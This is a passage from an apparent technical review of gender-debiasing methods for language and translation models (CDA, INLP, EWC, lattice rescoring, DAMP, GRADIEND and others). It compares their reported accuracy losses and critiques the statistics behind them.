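Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and debiasing the word vectors after training reduced bias by almost the same amount, but CDA lowered F1 by 0.08 points and debiasing the vectors lowered it by 3.06. The loss of accuracy therefore depended much more on the method than on how much bias it removed. Debiasing the vectors before training did little to reduce bias because the system relearned it. Debiasing them after training lowered accuracy because the system's later layers had adapted to the original vectors. Combining this with CDA also overcorrected, and the system favoured women for most occupations.

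Debiasing word vectors after training did far more damage to a small language model that Lu and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text. It raised perplexity from 83 to 1,128, while CDA raised it only to 84.

Lu and colleagues mention no repeated runs. If their F1 scores varied between seeds about as much as those of Orgad and colleagues, the changes of 0.1 or 0.2 points could easily be chance, but the losses of about 3 points could not.

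### Abusive-language detection

*Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) used about 18,000 tweets, a third of them labelled sexist. The dataset's creators had found sexist tweets by searching for terms such as "feminazi", and words for women were more common in the sexist tweets. A detector trained on such data may classify "You are a good woman" as sexist.

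Park and colleagues tried three remedies: debiased word vectors, gender swapping, and training the detector first on a larger, less biased set of 60,000 abusive and ordinary tweets. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random sexist tweet higher than a random non-sexist one. To measure bias, they wrote 576 pairs of sentences that differ only in a gendered word, then compared the rates of false alarms and missed abuse for the two genders. The results below are for a GRU, a network that processes text word by word.

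| Method | AUC on the original test set | False-alarm gap | Missed-abuse gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.254 | 0.301 |
| Debiased word vectors | 0.882 | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| Gender swapping | 0.879 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| Debiased vectors and swapping | 0.873 | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Larger dataset first | 0.874 | 0.181 | 0.241 |
| All three | 0.854 | 0.059 | 0.081 |

Gender swapping removed about 85% of both gaps and lowered AUC by 0.8 points. Adding debiased vectors almost eliminated the gaps and brought the total loss to 1.4 points. Using all three methods more than doubled that loss and left larger gaps than the first two methods together.

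Park and colleagues also tested two other types of network. Across the three types and six combinations of methods, AUC fell in all 18 cases, by 0.4 to 3.5 points. The 18 results are not independent, since each group of six shares one original model, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The original models' AUC scores are averages over ten runs, but the paper does not make clear whether the debiased models' scores are too.

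Some of the measured loss may not be real. The researchers point out that the ordinary test set has the same bias as the training data, so a detector can score higher on it by treating words for women as a sign of sexism. On the balanced sentence pairs, the GRU's AUC rose from 0.633 to 0.854 with all three methods, but only to 0.657 with gender swapping alone. Much of the improvement came from the larger dataset, from which the detector probably learned more about abusive language in general.

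### Occupation classification and nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which became one of the standard projection methods. It aims to make gender impossible to predict from a model's vectors with a linear classifier:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. With two genders, its weights define a single direction, w.
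2. Subtract each vector's component along w. The new vectors lie in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors x for which x·w is zero, so the classifier can no longer tell them apart.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors. It can usually still predict gender to some extent by using a different direction.
4. Remove that direction too, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds or until no new classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender.
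5. Combine all the removals into one matrix P, and multiply every vector by P before it reaches the task classifier.
6. Retrain the task classifier on the altered vectors, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

INLP needs repeated rounds because gender information is spread over many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the vectors of words with strong male or female associations. After ten rounds, a linear classifier could identify the association only 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% when they instead removed ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she". INLP does not remove nonlinear patterns, though. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier was right 49.3% of the time, but a small neural network was still right 85.0% of the time.

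They then predicted which of 28 professions each biography in Bias in Bios described, keeping a quarter of the biographies for testing. They trained each gender classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession, because vectors that don't reveal gender across the whole dataset might still reveal it among nurses, for example. The gap in the table is the typical difference between how often the system correctly identifies women's and men's professions, calculated as the root mean square over professions.

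| Text representation | Rounds of INLP | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2 | 80.1 | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| FastText word vectors | 150 | 78.1 | 73.0 | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9 | 75.2 | 0.184 | 0.095 |

With BERT, INLP halved the gap but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. With FastText, a set of ready-made word vectors, accuracy fell by 5.1 points. The paper mentions no repeated runs, but with 98,344 test biographies, the standard error from the choice of examples would be less than 0.2 points, so an unlucky test set does not explain these losses.

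Accuracy rose by 1.9 points when the classifier used simple word counts. The paper does not explain the increase. This representation has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, so removing 100 directions leaves most of its information intact. The projection may also have helped by making the classifier rely less on misleading words.

The test set was not balanced by gender, so part of the accuracy loss with BERT could come from no longer using gender as a clue. But LEACE, which removes a single direction, lowered accuracy on a similar task by no more than 2 points. Most of the gender gap returned, though, when Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier. INLP's gap of 0.095 was measured after retraining, so its larger loss of accuracy came with a more lasting reduction in bias.

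Another experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, this one on race, separates the accuracy lost by removing useful information from avoidable losses. They predicted whether tweets were happy or sad and varied how strongly mood was associated with the writer's race, as inferred from dialect. In the table, a share of 50% means no association.

| Share of happy tweets by Black writers | Accuracy before INLP (%) | Accuracy after INLP (%) | Accuracy cost |
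|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76 | 75 | 1 point |
| 60% | 78 | 74 | 4 points |
| 70% | 81 | 66 | 15 points |
| 80% | 84 | 67 | 17 points |

A classifier that stopped using race should score about 76% in every row. In the last row, this would account for about 8 points of the loss, roughly half. The rest suggests that INLP also removed information about mood. Stopping earlier would have avoided much of this damage, because accuracy in that condition barely fell during the first 180 rounds, while the gap between the two groups shrank considerably.

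*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) questioned whether INLP needs so many rounds. It compared 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors with a single, more carefully chosen projection. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the relationships between other words less. However, INLP scored better on a separate test of stereotypical associations.

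### Machine translation and forgetting

Many languages require a translator to choose a gender where English does not. In "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy", "she" refers to the doctor, so the German should use "die Ärztin", but a biased system may write the masculine "der Arzt". Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, tried to correct this by fine-tuning translation systems on just 388 sentences. Each sentence followed a pattern like "The engineer finished her work", and each of nearly 200 professions appeared once with "his" and once with "her".

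The fine-tuning took minutes, but it caused forgetting. Training on new examples changes weights that the model also uses for other sentences, and the 388 nearly identical training sentences contain nothing that would correct the resulting errors. Saunders and Byrne measured the loss in translation quality with BLEU, which scores translations from 0 to 100 by how many of their word sequences also appear in a human translation. They measured bias with WinoMT, a set of 3,888 sentences from WinoBias and Winogender. WinoMT accuracy is the share of translations that give the main person the correct grammatical gender.

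| System | German BLEU | German WinoMT (%) | Spanish BLEU | Spanish WinoMT (%) | Hebrew BLEU | Hebrew WinoMT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7 | 60.1 | 27.8 | 49.6 | 23.8 | 51.3 |
| Fine-tuned, stopped early | 40.8 | 78.3 | 26.7 | 68.6 | 22.9 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuned fully | 36.5 | 85.3 | 25.3 | 72.4 | 22.5 | 72.6 |
| Fine-tuned with EWC | 42.2 | 74.2 | 27.2 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 65.2 |
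| Original, rescored by early-stopped model | 42.7 | 74.5 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 23.9 | 58.4 |
| Original, rescored by fully tuned model | 42.5 | 81.7 | 27.7 | 68.4 | 23.6 | 63.8 |

Full fine-tuning raised WinoMT accuracy by more than 20 points in every language but lowered German BLEU by 6.2 points. Stopping training once BLEU on the validation data had fallen by 5% kept most of the accuracy gain and reduced the German loss to 1.9 points.

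Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) limits forgetting by making it expensive to change important weights. It minimises

L + λ Σⱼ Fⱼ(θⱼ − bⱼ)²

where L is the usual training loss on the new sentences, bⱼ is the original value of weight j and θⱼ is its new value. Fⱼ estimates how much the model's predictions on its original data depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that matter little for ordinary translation can still move freely. With EWC, the loss was 0.5 or 0.6 BLEU in all three languages. Saunders and Byrne chose the strength of the penalty partly by WinoMT accuracy, so the WinoMT scores for EWC may be slightly too high.

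Lattice rescoring avoids most of the problem by using both models:

1. The original model translates the sentence.
2. A program lists versions of that translation with different gender endings, such as "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin". This set of alternatives is the lattice.
3. The debiased model chooses the most probable version.

In rescoring, the debiased model can change only the gender of words in the translation, so its forgetting does little harm. Even rescoring with the fully tuned model lowered BLEU by at most 0.2, while German WinoMT accuracy rose by 21.6 points. The gains were smaller in Hebrew, where the original system was weaker. Rescoring cannot help if the first translation leaves out the profession or gets it wrong.

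Saunders and Byrne mention no repeated runs, but another of their experiments suggests how much BLEU can change without debiasing. They fine-tuned the original systems on sentences with gendered words from the systems' own training data, without swapping any genders. BLEU fell by 0.9 in German and 0.3 in Hebrew and rose by 0.5 in Spanish. The losses with EWC are similar in size, so they may have little to do with debiasing, but the 6.2-point loss is clearly too large to explain this way.

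An unchanged BLEU score is also weak evidence of how well a system handles gender. Only 11% to 12% of the sentences in the training data contain a gendered English word, and a wrong ending affects just a few words in a translation, so new gender mistakes would barely change the score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) found such mistakes in debiased versions of OPUS-MT, a family of open translation models. For one sentence that left a person's gender open, every translation sampled from the debiased Ukrainian model used a feminine noun.

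Forgetting also appears in *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025), a study of translation into English from languages such as Turkish and Finnish, which have a single pronoun for "he" and "she". Zahraei and Emami fine-tuned mBART-50, a translation model for 50 languages, to choose the right pronoun when the context reveals it and otherwise to write "one". The original model translates a Turkish sentence about Sally and Adam as "He runs faster", and the fine-tuned model writes "One runs faster". On sentences where a stereotype could influence the choice, the share of gender-neutral pronouns rose from 0.7% to 93.4%.

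Zahraei and Emami checked general quality on 1,497 sentences from OPUS-100, a collection of ordinary translations. BLEU fell from about 15 to 13, a loss of more than a tenth. Scores on COMET, a neural network trained to imitate human ratings of translations, fell in all six languages, by 0.14 to 0.21. Zahraei and Emami call the decrease slight. Some of it may come from the unusual use of "one" where the human translation has "he" or "she", and the paper does not separate this effect from forgetting. The only protection against forgetting it mentions is early stopping, so EWC or rescoring might have reduced the loss.

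### Abilities outside the task

A test on ordinary sentences covers most of what users could lose when a system only translates, but it does not measure the many other abilities of a general-purpose model. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, showed how much damage such a test can miss, using ordinary translation training with no debiasing. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a million pairs of English and Spanish sentences. They measured translation quality (COMET, here on a scale of 0 to 100), the average score on eight general benchmarks, and how well the model followed instructions about the gender, formality or length of a translation.

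| Training | COMET | General benchmarks | Translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| EWC | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| General and gender examples added | 87.0 | 61.7 | 51.2 |

Standard fine-tuning improved translation quality by a point, but the model lost more than half of its ability to follow translation instructions. It also lost 11 points on the general benchmarks, which include mathematics, coding and reading. A debiasing study that retrained a general model and tested it on a single task could miss similar losses.

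EWC prevented most of the general loss but hardly any of the loss in following instructions. Scholz and colleagues suggest that translation training keeps changing the weights used to follow these instructions, and that a fixed penalty is not enough to prevent this. This is a hypothesis, since they did not measure the changes in individual weights.

Adding 800 gender examples and 800 general ones to the training data preserved control over gender. When asked to give a person the opposite grammatical gender from the one in the English sentence, the model succeeded 77.9% of the time, compared with 17.8% after standard fine-tuning. Its control over formality did not improve. Adding examples of both gender and formality instructions raised the overall instruction score to 67.0 when the training examples used the same wording as the test. When the wording differed, the score was 33.7, barely better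 than after standard fine-tuning.

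## Debiasing methods compared on BERT and GPT-2

The losses in retrained task systems are hard to compare because each study used its own system, data and test. Meade and colleagues applied five debiasing methods to the same four models and tested the results the same way. The models were the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT whose layers share their weights) and the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that predicts text from left to right. All four date from 2018 or 2019, so the results are mainly useful for comparing the methods and seeing what the usual tests can detect.

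### Five methods on the same models

Meade and colleagues ran the methods as follows:

- For CDA, they trained each model for another 2,000 steps on a tenth of English Wikipedia, with gender-swapped copies of the sentences added.
- For extra dropout, they trained it for the same number of steps on a tenth of Wikipedia without swapping anything. BERT's dropout rates were the ones that Webster and colleagues had used.
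- For INLP, they trained the classifiers to tell apart sentences with male words, female words or neither. They ran 80 rounds on BERT but only 10 on GPT-2, where a large number of rounds was unstable.
- For SentenceDebias, they found the gender directions from Wikipedia sentences and, as with INLP, removed them from the model's final vectors.
- For Self-Debias, they used a prompt stating that the text to follow discriminates by gender.

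They measured perplexity on part of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the language modeling score on StereoSet without fine-tuning the models. For GLUE, they fine-tuned the models on all nine tasks and reported validation scores averaged over three training runs, without standard deviations. The third column below averages their scores for the eight GLUE tasks other than WNLI. Self-Debias has no GLUE score because it changes only how a model chooses its output words.

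| Model | GLUE average | GLUE without WNLI | Perplexity | Language modeling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 77.74 | 82.0 | 4.5 | 84.2 |
| CDA | 77.52 | 82.5 | 4.1 | 83.1 |
| Extra dropout | 76.28 | 81.2 | 4.2 | 83.0 |
| INLP | 76.76 | 82.2 | 6.2 | 80.6 |
| SentenceDebias | 77.81 | 82.0 | 4.5 | 84.2 |
| Self-Debias | | | 5.5 | 84.1 |
| GPT-2, original | 73.01 | 76.7 | 30.2 | 91.0 |
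| CDA | 74.21 | 78.2 | 35.3 | 90.4 |
| Extra dropout | 73.16 | 76.9 | 37.4 | 90.4 |
| INLP | 73.06 | 77.0 | 42.5 | 91.6 |
| SentenceDebias | 72.63 | 76.9 | 65.5 | 87.4 |
| Self-Debias | | | 31.9 | 89.1 |

BERT's figures are pseudo-perplexities and are not comparable with GPT-2's.

Meade and colleagues conclude that debiasing has little effect on GLUE scores. The individual task scores support this better than the averages do, because much of the apparent loss comes from WNLI, which has only 71 examples. With INLP, BERT's WNLI score fell from 43.7% to 32.9%, which by itself lowered the nine-task average by 1.2 points. The average fell by only 1.0 point, so BERT did slightly better on the other eight tasks combined.

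WNLI scores are also a poor measure of ability here. The original RoBERTa scores 56.3%, exactly what a model would get by always giving the more common answer, and the original BERT scores 43.7%, what a model would get by always giving the other answer. Both probably learned nothing useful from the task.

When WNLI is excluded, BERT with extra dropout is the only one of the eight debiased models with GLUE scores that did worse than its original. It lost 0.8 points, nearly all because of a lower score on CoLA, the grammar task. Most of GPT-2's gain from CDA also came from CoLA, where its score rose from 29.1 to 37.6 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

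Extra dropout did more harm to the other two models, lowering the nine-task average by 2.1 points for RoBERTa and 5.7 for ALBERT. ALBERT's CoLA score fell from 55.5 to 12.4. That score is an average over several runs, and some of them may have failed. Two runs at 0 and one near 37 would produce it, but the paper does not list the runs separately.

### What fine-tuning repairs

Some methods look much worse on perplexity than on GLUE. SentenceDebias more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next word piece fell by more than half. Yet GPT-2's GLUE average fell by only 0.4 points, and it didn't fall at all when WNLI was excluded. INLP raised perplexity by about 40% in both models, also with little effect on GLUE.

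Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn what debiasing removed. SentenceDebias and INLP change the vectors that feed directly into the word-prediction layer. That layer was trained on the original vectors, so its predictions immediately get worse, and perplexity is measured without any retraining to correct this. For a GLUE task, researchers replace that layer with a new classifier and train it on the altered vectors, and the earlier layers can adapt too.

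They did not test this explanation, but Webster and colleagues had already run a suitable experiment with BERT Large and ALBERT Large. The experiment covered three tasks: coreference resolution on OntoNotes, predicting occupations from biographies, and STS-B, a GLUE task in which the model rates how similar two sentences are. For coreference, Webster's team froze the language model and trained only a small classifier on top. For the other two tasks, they fine-tuned the whole model.

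| Task and measure | Model | Original | Extra dropout | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference (F1), model frozen | BERT Large | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| | ALBERT Large | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| STS-B (correlation with human ratings) | BERT Large | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| | ALBERT Large | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Occupations (accuracy) | BERT Large | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | ALBERT Large | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

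Each figure is the average of five training runs. The standard deviations are 0.01 or less, except for BERT with extra dropout on STS-B, where it is 0.15. Four runs at 0.89 and one at 0.55 would give almost exactly the reported average and spread, so the apparent loss of seven points may come from a single failed run.

The five-point loss on coreference is much too large to be variation between runs. It occurred when the language model was frozen, so training could not repair any damage from debiasing. The same model had no visible loss on the occupation task. This fits the relearning explanation, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

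In a second experiment on STS-B, Webster and colleagues froze more and more of BERT Large's 24 layers before fine-tuning. With most layers trainable, all the models did well, apart from the unstable runs with extra dropout. With most layers frozen, the dropout model's accuracy fell, while the CDA model kept up with the original throughout. They conclude that dropout had removed some useful features; CDA apparently did much less damage.

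Fine-tuning can also restore some of the bias. During training on STS-B, the models' associations between professions and gender either grew stronger or stayed at zero, though they remained weaker in the debiased models than in the original. Freezing 16 layers of the dropout model reduced these associations further while accuracy remained high. A developer can therefore freeze layers to preserve more of the debiasing, but this risks also preserving damage that debiasing did to the model.

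These losses come from using dropout at a strong setting. Webster and colleagues tried several dropout rates and reported the ones that reduced gender associations most, so a milder setting might have caused smaller losses.

### The problem of unequal training

In the comparison by Meade and colleagues, BERT's perplexity fell by 8% after CDA and by 6% after extra dropout. Swapping pronouns or switching off more of the network seems unlikely to make a model better at predicting Wikipedia articles. Meade and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from the additional training on Wikipedia, which could also have hidden some harm from the debiasing itself.

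However, more training does not always help. The table shows language modeling scores for the two methods that involved extra training, with standard deviations over three seeds.

| Model | Original | CDA | Extra dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.17 | 83.21 ± 0.11 | 83.14 ± 0.09 |
| ALBERT | 89.77 | 78.30 ± 1.20 | 77.51 ± 0.58 |
| RoBERTa | 88.93 | 88.83 ± 0.16 | 88.84 ± 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | 91.01 | 90.41 ± 0.06 | 90.44 ± 0.03 |

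CDA and extra dropout work quite differently, yet within each model they led to almost the same score. Both involved 2,000 steps of additional training on Wikipedia. Swapping religious words such as "church" and "mosque" instead of gendered ones also gave BERT nearly the same score, 83.16. The simplest explanation is that the additional training caused most of the change, including ALBERT's loss of about 12 points.

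Checking this would take a control model, meaning the original after the same additional training without the debiasing. The total loss would then split into two parts:

original − debiased = (original − control) + (control − debiased)

The change in score from the original model to the control is the effect of more training, and the change from the control to the debiased model is the effect of debiasing. If ordinary training also brought BERT down to 83.2, the one-point drop would be due to the extra training and not to CDA. Someone deciding whether to replace a model already in use still needs the total change, because users would experience both effects.

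Webster and colleagues came closer to equal training in their CDA experiment. They trained BERT Large from scratch on text with gender-swapped copies for one million steps, the same number as the original. Its scores stayed within about a point of the original's on all three tasks. This is better evidence that CDA does little harm, although it rests on one pre-training run of each kind. Their dropout model received 100,000 steps on top of the original million, so its comparison with the original was unequal.

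A control can even turn an apparent gain into a loss. Ghanbarzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Gender-tuning*, debias a model while fine-tuning it for a task. The method hides the gendered words in a training sentence, lets the model fill the gaps, and trains it to give the altered sentence its original label. "He" might become "she" or "the" in a film review, for example, while the review stays positive. The training objective is

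L = αL₁ + (1 − α)L₂

where L₁ is the error in filling the gaps, L₂ is the error in classifying the sentence, and α sets their relative weight.

They also trained models with 5% of the words in each sentence replaced at random, whether or not those words related to gender.

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random words replaced | Gendered words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 91.97 | 92.66 | 92.10 |
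| BERT, CoLA | 56.51 | 56.85 | 56.60 |
| BERT, QNLI | 91.30 | 91.61 | 91.32 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 93.57 | 93.92 | 93.69 |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 57.35 | 57.55 | 58.54 |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 92.03 | 92.51 | 92.09 |

Gender-tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons, and Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues describe it as improving accuracy. But it did worse than random replacement in five of the six, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Its gains over ordinary fine-tuning may therefore come from the more varied training text rather than from removing stereotypes.

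Random replacement is an imperfect control because it alters every sentence, while Gender-tuning changes only those with gendered words. The differences are also tiny. SST-2 has 872 validation reviews, so BERT's gain of 0.13 points from Gender-tuning is about one review.

Another variant showed the effect of additional training more clearly. The researchers first trained RoBERTa to fill in missing gendered words in the task's own sentences, then fine-tuned it normally. Its CoLA score rose from 57.4 to 62.1, but its bias also rose, from 0.21 to 0.27 on SEAT, a test of how closely a model's sentence vectors associate gender with subjects such as careers or science. Accuracy can therefore rise after a supposed debiasing step that did not reduce bias.

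### The dispute over whether a loss is unavoidable

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, argue that a model need not lose accuracy if the correction is confined to its word embeddings, the vectors that represent words on entry to the network. Let f(x, k) be the probability that the model continues a sentence about a profession with "he", where x is the profession's embedding and k stands for the weights in the later layers. Let x₀ and k₀ be the values they would have without bias. The total bias is then

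f(x, k) − f(x₀, k₀) = [f(x, k) − f(x₀, k)] + [f(x₀, k) − f(x₀, k₀)]

The first bracket is the bias from the embedding, and the second is the bias from the later layers. They propose to correct only x and leave k unchanged, because they think earlier methods lost accuracy by also changing the later layers.

The equation is correct, but it would hold for any function f, because f(x₀, k) cancels out. It separates two sources of bias but does not measure accuracy. Even if the later layers are kept fixed, they may work less well with a new embedding, because the embedding of "nurse" also helps the model predict words that have nothing to do with gender.

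The DAMP method has GPT-2 write short openings about each profession, such as "The nurse said that". It then adjusts the profession's embedding until "he" and "she" are about equally likely to come next, with a penalty for moving the embedding far from its original position.

| GPT-2 version | Perplexity before | Perplexity after DAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 25.2 | 26.3 |
| Medium | 18.5 | 36.9 |
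| Large | 16.4 | 16.5 |
| XL | 14.8 | 15.0 |

Perplexity rose in every version. The increase was only about 1% in the two largest models, but perplexity doubled in the medium one, so restricting changes to the embeddings does not reliably prevent damage. The medium model's GLUE average fell by just 0.15 points, another example of how little GLUE shows about word prediction.

Shared word pieces are one way the damage could spread. GPT-2 splits rare words into pieces, and "jeweler" and "entertainer" end in the same one. DAMP gives that piece the average of the corrections for the different professions, and this affects every other word that contains the piece. All four versions have this problem, so it alone can't explain why the medium version did so much worse.

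The comparison with older methods is less informative. Liu and colleagues report a perplexity of about 7 × 10¹⁶ for the small GPT-2 after INLP, whereas Meade and colleagues measured 42.5. A model that gave equal probability to each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 word pieces would have a perplexity of about 50,000. Liu and colleagues' figure is about a trillion times higher, which suggests a problem with the settings or the implementation, so it is weak evidence about INLP itself.

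Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, obtained mixed results on BERT. They continued its training on books, teaching it to predict hidden nouns without access to the gendered words in the sentence, and to predict hidden gendered words without access to the nouns. They also penalized it for giving paired words such as "he" and "she" different scores. After fine-tuning, the SST-2 score rose from 92.6 to 93.4, QNLI stayed at 91.3, and CoLA fell from 57.6 to 54.1.

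They suggest that the model did worse on CoLA because it no longer distinguished male names from female ones. For example, judging the grammar of the CoLA sentence "Harry coughed himself into a fit" involves knowing that "himself" fits "Harry". If this explanation is right, the loss came from removing gender information that the task needs, and a method that removes only stereotypes could avoid it.

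However, the drop in CoLA only weakly supports that explanation. Extra dropout lowered BERT's CoLA score by six points without targeting gender, so CoLA may be sensitive to further changes in the model. The gain on SST-2 could likewise come from the additional training on books. Scoring sentences with and without gendered words separately would test the explanation more directly.

Results for the same method also differ between studies. Yarrabelly and colleagues list a loss of 2.7 points on SST-2 for SentenceDebias, and Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues list 2.9. Meade and colleagues found a loss of only 0.3 points when they ran the method themselves. A new method can therefore look better or worse depending on which figures its developers use for the older one.

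### The comparison repeated with confidence intervals

Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, repeated this kind of comparison on seven models: two sizes of BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa-large, GPT-2 and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They added the SuperGLUE benchmark and several newer debiasing methods.

Their own method, GRADIEND, edits a model's weights using gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to make a given word more likely. In "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", the gradients for "she" and "he" differ mainly in what concerns gender. A small network learns to compress a gradient into a single number h, close to 1 for one gender and −1 for the other, and to turn that number back into a direction of change for the weights. The edited weights are

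W + α(hD + b)

where W holds the original weights, D and b are learned, and α sets the size of the edit. Drechsel and Herbold tried 240 combinations of h and α for each model. They kept the one that best balanced male and female names while preserving word prediction on neutral text. The older methods mostly ran with settings from earlier work, which may give GRADIEND some advantage.

The table shows average changes in score, so a negative number means the score fell. The column for the earlier study shows Meade and colleagues' results, averaged over their four models.

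| Method | GLUE, earlier study | GLUE, new study | SuperGLUE | Language modeling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | −0.1 | +0.45 | +1.37 | +0.23 |
| Extra dropout | −2.3 | −3.09 | −0.42 | −2.11 |
| INLP | −0.1 | +0.13 | −0.82 | +0.10 |
| SentenceDebias | −0.2 | −0.44 | −0.08 | −0.52 |
| LEACE | | +0.01 | −1.71 | −0.49 |
| GRADIEND | | 0.00 | −0.63 | −0.73 |

Extra dropout again lowered GLUE scores the most, and the average effects of the other three older methods were again within half a point of zero. The two studies' results are not fully independent, because Drechsel and Herbold used the earlier study's code, including its additional training on Wikipedia. The apparent gains from CDA may therefore again come from that training. Drechsel and Herbold left the Llama models out of the CDA and dropout tests because the additional training would have been too expensive.

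Unlike the earlier study, this one gives 95% confidence intervals, obtained by resampling the test examples. The margin of error for a single model's GLUE average was between 1.0 and 2.0 points. Every average GLUE change in the table except dropout's is smaller than that. Averaging over several models reduces the uncertainty, but by less than if each model had answered different questions.

The margins for single tasks depend heavily on the number of examples.

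| Task | Validation examples | Margin of error in points |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | 40,430 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| RTE | 277 | 3.2 to 6.3 |
| WNLI | 71 | 4.5 to 11.9 |

A 12-point error on WNLI changes the nine-task average by 1.3 points. On CoLA, the margin reached 6.3 points, more than the 3.5-point loss that Yarrabelly and colleagues reported.

These intervals are for each model's score, not for the difference between an original and a debiased model. Drechsel and Herbold call an improvement significant only if the two intervals do not overlap. With margins of 1.5 points, that requires a difference of more than 3 points, whereas an ordinary unpaired comparison would require about 2.1, and comparing the models question by question would usually require less. This strict rule guards against false claims of improvement, but it makes harm easy to miss when applied to losses.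 The intervals also leave out part of the variation between training runs, because only the examples are resampled and the three seeds stay the same.

The averages can also hide differences between models. The older models were fine-tuned before the GLUE test, while the Llama models were tested without fine-tuning and so could not relearn anything lost in debiasing. GRADIEND's average change of zero on GLUE could combine a loss in one group with a gain in the other.

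Drechsel and Herbold also tried applying GRADIEND after fine-tuning, so no later training could repair any damage. They tested it on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a SuperGLUE task about resolving pronouns. Accuracy held up in seven of ten cases and fell by about 10, 26 and 27 points in the other three.

These results are hard to interpret because most of the models had probably not learned the task. The validation set has 104 examples, and always giving the more common answer scores 63.46%. Several models scored exactly that before and after debiasing. In the two largest drops, accuracy fell to 36.54%, the score for always giving the other answer. A small change in the weights could flip a model from one constant answer to the other without removing any knowledge. Repeating the experiment on a task the models can do, such as SST-2 or QNLI, would be a much better test of what fine-tuning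 repairs.

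## Debiasing methods tested on recent large language models

Researchers usually test a recent large language model after debiasing without training it further, often with a few worked examples in the prompt. This leaves no later training to repair damage from the debiasing, as it may have done for BERT on GLUE. Shrestha and Srinivasan tested their adjusted Llama models this way and found hardly any loss in accuracy. Lan and colleagues compared six methods on three models, and some of the methods lowered average accuracy by 8 points or more.

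The models were Microsoft's Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. All three are far smaller than the leading chat models of 2026.

### Six methods on three models

BiasDPO and GenderAlign use preference training. *GenderAlign* (2024) provides 8,000 dialogues about gender, each with a better and a worse answer. SynDebias, from *ChatGPT Based Data Augmentation for Improved Parameter-Efficient Debiasing of LLMs* (2024), trains a model on examples that ChatGPT wrote. BiasEdit changes a model's weights, and DSO steers its activations. Lan and colleagues' method, Acmite, trains a small add-on, or adapter, and switches it on only for some inputs.

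The table shows average accuracy on ARC-Challenge (science questions), GSM8K (math word problems) and PIQA (common sense about physical objects).

| Method | Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.10 | 68.21 | 75.54 |
| DSO | 73.08 | 68.05 | 75.59 |
| SynDebias | 72.95 | 68.28 | 75.58 |
| Acmite | 73.24 | 68.08 | 74.29 |
| GenderAlign | 70.26 | 65.52 | 67.94 |
| BiasDPO | 73.37 | 66.36 | 67.51 |
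| BiasEdit | 57.77 | 57.80 | 67.19 |

DSO and SynDebias kept accuracy within 0.2 points of the original on every model, while GenderAlign and BiasEdit lowered it on all three. BiasDPO left accuracy unchanged on Phi-4-mini but lowered it by 1.9 points on Qwen and 8.0 points on Llama.

The averages also hide large differences between the three tests. The next table shows the points lost on each test. A negative number means the score rose.

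| Method | Model | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasDPO | Phi-4-mini | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 5.9 | −3.1 | 2.8 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3 | 4.2 | 12.7 |
| GenderAlign | Phi-4-mini | 5.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 4.1 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| BiasEdit | Phi-4-mini | 23.6 | 4.4 | 18.1 |
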